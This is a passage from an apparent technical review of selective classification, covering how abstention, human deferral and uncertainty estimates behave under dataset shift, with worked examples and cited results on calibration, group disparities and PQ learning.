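Abstaining also didn't damage the software's reputation, as the groups' ratings of its performance, competence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly. But the ratings were just as high when the software was wrong on all ten ambiguous phrases, so they mainly show that people couldn't tell how good it was. The study was short and the stakes were low. Every difficult phrase was ambiguous, so the study didn't test how people respond when a system abstains because a case is unfamiliar. It also didn't test whether explaining the cause would help them.

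Showing a confidence score with a model's suggestion may not solve the problem. Nalisnick and colleagues cite two user studies in which better-calibrated scores did not lead to better decisions. In one, people did better when the scores were deliberately skewed. One theoretical explanation they cite is that a score calibrated only on the model's features ignores what the person already knows, so the person can't tell how much weight to give it.

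### Deferral in deployed systems

Online content moderation is the clearest example of deferral in regular use. Nalisnick and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a model detects obviously prohibited posts and people decide the ambiguous ones. Routing posts by the model's confidence in this way can still suit the task, because moderators bring cultural context and common sense that the model may lack. That information is most useful when the model's features don't settle the answer.

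A classifier may be equally unsure about a post whose meaning depends on context and a post in a dialect it has hardly seen, so its confidence alone doesn't distinguish them. A moderator who knows the context can help with the first post, but the second needs someone who reads the dialect. A system that estimated noise and sparsity separately could in principle send the two posts to different people.

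None of the routing studies above reports on a deployed system that does this in moderation, medical triage or fraud review, so they don't show whether such systems exist or whether one would make fewer errors than routing on confidence. An organisation that already defers cases could compare the two by sending a small random share of all cases to people, including those where the model is confident. Without that sample, it has human answers only for the cases its current rule selects, and it can't measure how well a different rule would have done.

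## What dataset shift does to the estimates

Most of the estimates and rules described so far assume that new cases resemble the training data. This can stop being true when a hospital buys a new scanner, a disease becomes more common or a company starts selling in another country. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* notes that most work on abstention has considered only the ideal setting, where the distribution doesn't change. When it does, the noise and sparsity estimates can fail separately or together.

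### Kinds of shift

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists three common categories of dataset shift. Covariate shift changes only which inputs occur, semantic shift introduces new classes, and concept drift changes the label probabilities for the same inputs.

The mildest covariate shift only makes some familiar inputs more common. The estimates for each input remain valid, as NUQ's theorem assumes, but the averages change. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of clear cases and 30% of ambiguous ones, and ambiguous cases rise from 10% to 40% of the total. A rule that abstains on every ambiguous case keeps its selective risk at 2%, but its coverage falls from 90% to 60%. A rule that always abstains on 10% of cases now has to answer most of the ambiguous ones, so its selective risk rises from 2% to 11%.

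The table shows what happens to the two estimates under this and other changes.

| What changes | Noise estimate | Sparsity estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs become more or less common | Still valid | Still valid |
| Inputs fall in a gap and the embedding keeps them apart | Extrapolated | Rises |
| Inputs fall in a gap but the embedding maps them onto familiar ones | Copied from the familiar inputs | Stays low |
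| A new class appears | Covers only the known classes | Rises only if the embedding keeps the class apart |
| Label probabilities change where data are dense | Out of date | Stays low |

The last row includes changes in how common each class is. Suppose the share of patients with a disease falls from 50% to 10%, while patients with and without it look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease fall to a ninth of their old value for every input. A patient whose probability was 0.9 now has a probability of 0.5, although the classifier still reports 0.9 and has plenty of similar patients in its training data. Anyone who knows the new share can correct for this, but only if patients within each class look the same as before.

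### A change where data are dense

Suppose a classifier predicts whether patients will recover within a month. One input has 100 neighbours in the training data, 95 of them positive. With a uniform prior the posterior is Beta(96, 6), which has a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The hospital then changes the treatment, and the true probability of recovery for such patients falls to 0.6.

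The estimated chance of error is still 6%, but the actual chance is now 40%. A classifier that abstains when the estimate exceeds 20% still predicts, and so does one that abstains when epistemic uncertainty is high. Both the error estimate and the epistemic uncertainty depend only on the old labels and the input's position, which have not changed.

New labels correct the estimate slowly if we add them to the old ones. If 60% of the new labels are positive, it takes about 72 of them to bring the posterior mean down to 0.8, where the rule would start to abstain. Using only the new labels is much faster. After 12 positive and 8 negative labels, the posterior is Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 0.59. But discarding the old labels for all patients would make the data sparse for those whom the new treatment doesn't affect.

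A change in the noise rate can look like a change in the patients. Suppose the treatment stays the same, but new record-keeping software flips 30% of the labels at random. By the flip formula, patients whose true probability of a positive outcome is 0.95 are now labeled positive 68% of the time. The old predictions are still right for 95% of these patients, so abstaining because of the new labels would be a mistake. Reliably checking some patients' outcomes would show whether the patients or the records had changed.

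### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

Feature collapse can make every estimate computed from the embedding miss a shift. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs. If ear shape is enough to separate the classes, the embedding can keep ear shape and drop everything else. A photograph of a fox with cat-like ears then lands among the cats, where it has many close neighbours with consistent labels. A kernel vote, a density score and a Gaussian process will therefore all indicate little noise and little sparsity.

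Dropping information can be harmless. A network that ignores brightness may classify cats correctly at night, and a sparsity score that reacted to brightness would wrongly flag those images. Training provides no way to identify which ignored features will matter later, because none of them made a difference to the training labels.

Lehmann and colleagues found a related pattern in satellite and aerial images. They took 16 fixed image networks, trained a linear classifier on each network's embeddings, and tested it on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. Eight networks had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. They left the last network, which used random filters, out of the comparison of embeddings.

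| Measure on corrupted images | Satellite or aerial pretraining | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between clean and corrupted embeddings (1 = same geometry) | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Correlation between an embedding's movement and confidence | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Confident errors among embeddings that moved more than the median | 14% of all images | 6% of all images |

The embeddings from satellite pretraining changed less, and the classifiers' confidence hardly responded to those changes. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the linear classifier never receives the signal it would need to lower its confidence. Their evidence is a correlation across a few networks that also differ in size and design. One network, Panopticon, had a similarity of 0.79 but made confident errors of this kind on only 3% of images. The similarity measure also compares the arrangement of a whole set of embeddings,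 so it would stay high if they all moved together into an empty region, and a high value therefore doesn't prove collapse.

### Noise estimates far from the data

A noise estimate is a function fitted to labels, so where there are no labels, its value comes from the function's assumed form or from the prior. Suppose a logistic regression with one feature has learned $\theta=1/(1+e^{-x})$ from inputs between −2 and 2. At the edge of the data, x = 2, the estimated chance of error is 12%. At x = 10 it is about 0.005%, although the training data has no labels near that input.

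Other models fall back on their priors, which is why the isolated input's aleatoric uncertainty under 0/1 loss was 0.25 with one prior and 0.08 with another. Where data is sparse, the same input can look noisy or certain depending on the model, so a rule that relies on the noise estimate there may abstain or predict without good reason.

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) measured both estimates on data outside the training range. They chose the two most influential numerical features in each dataset and moved every case in the top or bottom 2.5% of either feature from the training set to the test set. These cases made up roughly half of the test set. The table compares an ensemble of ten small networks in this setting with the same kind of ensemble on an ordinary random split. The classification figures are entropies,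 and the house price figures are variances, with prices scaled from 0 to 1.

| Task | Aleatoric, ordinary | Aleatoric, shifted | Epistemic, ordinary | Epistemic, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.264 | 0.222 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Breast cancer | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Nasal or oral vowel | 0.316 | 0.334 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| California house prices | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.386 |

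On the income data, the noise estimate fell by 0.042 and the sparsity estimate rose by only 0.004, so the ensemble was more certain overall about a test set full of unusual people. The added certainty may have been justified, since incomes could be easier to predict at the extremes of some features. But the training set contained no such people, so it couldn't be used to check this.

On house prices, the sparsity estimate clearly detected the shift but was too large. The ensemble's total predicted variance was 0.417, about thirteen times its average squared error of 0.03 (a typical error of about 0.18). A single network's predicted variance was too small, at 0.044 compared with a squared error of about 0.29. A few extreme inputs may dominate these averages, because the single network still had the best calibrated prediction intervals.

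The size of the sparsity signal also depends on the method. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights to save computation, predicted house prices about as accurately as the full ensemble under the shift, but its epistemic variance was 0.073, less than a fifth of the full ensemble's. A threshold chosen for one method therefore won't suit the other. Ranking predictions by uncertainty was more reliable. Blørstad and colleagues found that withholding the most uncertain predictions still helped on the shifted data, with patterns similar to those on ordinary data.

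### Abstention on corrupted images

Larger shifts can damage the ranking too. Rabanser and Papernot's bound on the selective-classification gap has a separate term for shift. They tested a network that abstains when its highest class probability is low. One test used CIFAR-10C, which applies fifteen kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and compression, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. Rabanser (2025) reports in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that the average gap across all levels of coverage grew from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity.

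Rabanser and Papernot also used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, and tested the network on images from a hospital system that was absent from training. The gap widened again. This test is more realistic because the differences between hospitals arose naturally.

The gap depends on how many errors the classifier makes as well as how well its confidence ranks them. If a classifier has accuracy a and its confidence contains no information, the average gap is $-a\ln a$, which is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.35 at 50%. Some growth in the gap is therefore inevitable when accuracy falls.

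The same formula helps interpret the results of Lehmann and colleagues, who measured abstention on four sets of satellite and aerial images. The last two columns of the next table are approximate because they are calculated from the average accuracy.

| Images | Accuracy | Average gap | Gap if the order were random | Largest possible gain from rejecting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 | 9 points |
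| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 | 4 points |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 | 2 points |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 47% | 0.148 | 0.35 | 5 points |

As the corruption became more severe, the gain in accuracy from rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions fell towards zero. It went slightly below zero for the random-filter network under cloud and for three satellite networks under sensor noise. In those cases, the networks rejected predictions that were more accurate on average than the ones they kept.

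Part of this decline was unavoidable. When only 15% of predictions are right, rejecting a tenth of them raises accuracy by less than two points, even with a perfect ranking. But the ranking also got worse. The average gap was about a quarter of the value a random ranking would give on clean images, half at cloud severity 3 and 70% at severity 5.

Confidence levels failed more seriously than the ranking. Under the heaviest cloud, the average difference between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the network, and almost every network was overconfident. Under a rule with a fixed penalty for abstaining, the networks would have kept answering cases that they mostly got wrong. Testing on clean images would not have identified the safest network, because the networks' calibration rankings on clean images and at cloud severity 3 had a correlation of only 0.07.

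Heavy cloud also hides the ground, which adds noise that no classifier could remove. Lehmann and colleagues therefore treat their corruptions as covariate shift only while the label is still recoverable. When the image contains no information about the label, a classifier should predict the class frequencies, but most of the classifiers they tested did not.

### Averaging over networks

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared many methods on increasingly shifted data and found that all of their uncertainty estimates got worse. Temperature scaling worked on data like the training data but often failed under shift, while ensembles were generally the most reliable under shift.

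Later results support the first finding more clearly than the second. For the satellite networks at cloud severity 3, temperature scaling left the average calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before. Ensembles of five linear classifiers helped somewhat at that severity, but for one network they made calibration worse at severity 5. These ensembles were weak because all five members used the same fixed embedding. If the embedding has lost the information that an image is unusual, no member can use it. Separately trained networks can at least learn different features.

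Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) that a more exact Bayesian average can do worse than a single network on shifted data. They traced this to features that never vary in training. In the handwritten digits of MNIST, for example, some pixels near the border are always black. The weights on these pixels have no effect on the training predictions, so their posterior is the same as their prior. When noise brightens the pixels, each sampled network adds a different random amount to its scores. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the unused weights towards zero, so a single network largely ignores the noise.

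A linear model with a probit link shows the effect on confidence. Suppose the score for a digit is 2 and is known exactly, so the predicted probability is Φ(2), or 0.98. Then 100 border pixels change from 0 to 0.3, and each has a weight with prior variance 1. The variance of the score rises by 100 × 0.09 = 9, and the predicted probability falls to Φ(2/√10), or 0.74. The rise in epistemic uncertainty is reasonable, since nothing in the data shows that these pixels are irrelevant. In a network with several layers, though, the random signals also distort later features and can change the predicted class. Izmailov and colleagues proposed priors that keep the weights small in directions where the training data don't vary, which works if those directions are irrelevant.

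Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with an approximate Gaussian process. This roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy, but raised the calibration error on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108. They used a linear kernel because a distance-based kernel gave unstable results for several networks. With a linear kernel, the variance depends on the direction and length of the embedding, so the variance can be low even in a gap between training examples.

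### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Average results can also hide a shift that affects only some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) showed that abstention can raise average accuracy while increasing the difference in accuracy between groups.

| Group | Accuracy before | Withheld, right / wrong | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
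| Majority | 90% | 30 / 50 | 95% |
| Minority | 60% | 15 / 5 | 56% |
| All | 87% | 45 / 55 | 92% |

Abstaining raises overall accuracy by about 5 points but widens the accuracy gap between the majority and the minority from 30 points to 39. The classifier also withholds 20% of minority cases, compared with 9% of majority cases. This happens when the classifier relies on a pattern that holds for the majority but fails for the minority, so it makes confident errors on the minority. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy in every group when they first trained the models to have similar accuracy across groups, which requires group labels.

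A sparsity score doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the minority is rare in training and the embedding separates it from the majority, the score may withhold all 100 of its cases. The classifier then makes no errors on this group, but only because it gives the group no automated answers. Whether that is better depends on what happens to the withheld cases. Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting each part of the gap separately for sensitive groups and documenting how the organisation handles cases after abstention.

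An organisation could also create such a pattern on purpose. In the same thesis, Rabanser describes an attack called Mirage, which trains a network to give uncertain predictions for a chosen group. For members of the group, training pulls the class probabilities close to uniform but leaves the correct class slightly ahead. Accuracy stays high, so checking accuracy alone doesn't reveal the attack. The organisation can then refuse service to these people on the grounds of uncertainty. The proposed defence is to check calibration on reference data that include the group, where the network will be clearly underconfident. Random errors in the training labels also produce underconfidence, so it doesn't prove intent.

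### Remedies based on distance

Distance-preserving training, SNGP's defence against feature collapse, works only if distances between inputs reflect differences that matter. Moving a photograph a few pixels sideways can change most of its pixel values without changing what it shows, while a small lesion alters only a few pixels. Even if the distances are informative, the method can't detect when the labels change but the inputs look the same.

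A sparsity score also needs to work together with the predicted probabilities. Suppose an input has a probability u of being a kind of case the classifier doesn't cover, and answering such a case always counts as an error. If e is the chance of error on a familiar case, the expected loss from answering is

$$(1-u)\,e+u.$$

With e = 0.05 and u = 0.3, the expected loss from predicting is 0.335, so a rule with a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining would abstain. With u = 0.01, the expected loss falls to about 0.06 and the rule would predict. Calculating u requires assuming how common unfamiliar cases are and where they lie, as a Dirichlet process mixture does.

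Some methods build a joint score without estimating u. ViM, which Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how far an embedding lies outside the main directions in which the training embeddings vary. It rescales this distance to match, on average, the largest class score in training, then treats it as the score of an additional class. If the class scores are 5 and 1 and the rescaled distance is 5, the additional class gets a softmax probability of about 0.5. If the distance doubles, the probability rises to 0.99. An ambiguous input with class scores of 3 and 3 and a distance of 5 gets 0.79, so class overlap also raises the probability. This may help a system that should withhold both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, but the score doesn't show which kind an input is. The method also fails if the unfamiliar inputs stay within the main directions.

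Lehmann and colleagues describe a practical example, SHRUG-FM, which maps burn scars, floods and landslides. It combines signs of unfamiliarity in both the geophysical inputs and the embedding with uncertainty about the task. Using the inputs directly gives it some protection if the embedding has collapsed. Lehmann and colleagues leave open whether signals from the embedding can also improve calibration under shift.

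### Reweighting, audits and deferral

Under covariate shift, importance weighting can adapt the classifier by weighting each training example by how common such inputs are now, divided by how common they were in training. The two sets of inputs must overlap, because weighting cannot make up for missing training examples. Even with overlap, suppose half the cases in use resemble only 1% of 10,000 training examples. Those 100 examples get a weight of 50 each and the others about 0.5. By the formula for the effective number of neighbours, the weighted set is worth only about 400 equally weighted examples.

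Rabanser and Papernot also list test-time adaptation as a remedy, which adjusts the network on unlabelled cases as they arrive. One version, Tent, changes the network to reduce the entropy, or uncertainty, of its predictions. This can restore accuracy if most of the original predictions are right. But it lowers entropy even if the labels are no less noisy, so entropy is no longer a reliable estimate of label noise.

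Statistical tests can also compare recent inputs with the training inputs and flag differences. They can detect a harmful change only if it alters the inputs, so they would miss the change of treatment described above, which only new labels can reveal.

A small audit is often enough if it covers the right cases. In that example, the expected error rate was 6% and the true rate rose to 40%. Suppose the hospital checks the outcomes of 20 such patients and raises an alarm if at least five predictions are wrong. The chance of an alarm is 95% after the change and 0.6% if nothing has changed. But if these patients are 1% of all cases, a simple random sample would need about 2,000 cases to include 20 of them. An audit also needs reliable labels that arrive before the next change, and it must include cases on which the classifier was confident.

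Deferral can account for shift by updating the expected losses of both the model and the person. Updating only the model's loss amounts to assuming that the shift doesn't affect people. That is plausible when a new scanner alters image contrast in a way doctors can easily adjust to, but wrong when cloud hides the ground from everyone, in which case the useful response is to request another image. Shift can also send more cases to review than people have time for, and choosing among them by expected gain requires some human answers collected after the shift.

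### PQ learning

PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives a formal guarantee even if the test inputs are completely different from the training inputs. The learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q, and it may abstain. The guarantee is that it rarely abstains on inputs from P and rarely errs on the inputs from Q that it answers.

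The learner looks for rules that fit the training labels equally well but disagree about the new inputs, and it abstains where they disagree. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 10, with negative labels below 4 and positive labels above, and the new inputs are near 20. If the possible rules are intervals of positive labels, "positive from 4 upwards" and "positive from 4 to 10" both fit the training data but disagree at 20, so the learner abstains there. If the only possible rules are "positive above some cutoff", all those that fit agree at 20, and the learner predicts. The new inputs are equally far from the training data in both cases, so distance alone doesn't determine whether the learner abstains.

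A learner that abstains wherever any two such rules disagree could abstain almost everywhere if the set of rules is large. The unlabelled inputs help it pick a few disagreements that matter for the new data. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends this idea to sequences of actions, such as driving. The learner has demonstrations from an expert in one environment, and recordings from another that show the situations the expert met but not the expert's actions. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit them, called validators, would act differently.

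A small set of validators is enough because of symmetry. Suppose we draw 20 validators and one more policy at random from the same distribution. Each of the 21 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy in use, so the extra policy disagrees before all the validators at most 1 time in 21, or about 5%. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to turn this into a guarantee that holds for every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's own.

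The amount of data required doesn't grow with sequence length if the total cost of a sequence is bounded. For deterministic policies it grows like $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\epsilon$ is the allowed rate of stopping and excess cost. With a million candidates, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a total cost of at most 1, this comes to about 5,500 sequences from each environment, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Applying the original method separately at each step would multiply the bound by the square of the number of steps, which is 10,000 for a sequence of 100 steps.

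Randomness in the expert's actions, which corresponds to label noise here, makes the problem harder. Goel and colleagues prove that with such randomness the number of labelled examples must grow at least as fast as $1/\epsilon^3$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks, even for a single step. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, $1/\epsilon^3$ is 20 times as large as $1/\epsilon^2$.

The basic guarantee also assumes that the candidates include the expert's policy and that the expert behaves the same way in both environments. Goel and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually as these assumptions fail. In the hospital example, the treatment changed the outcomes for patients who looked the same as before. Unlabelled records would show no difference, so PQ learning would keep predicting.
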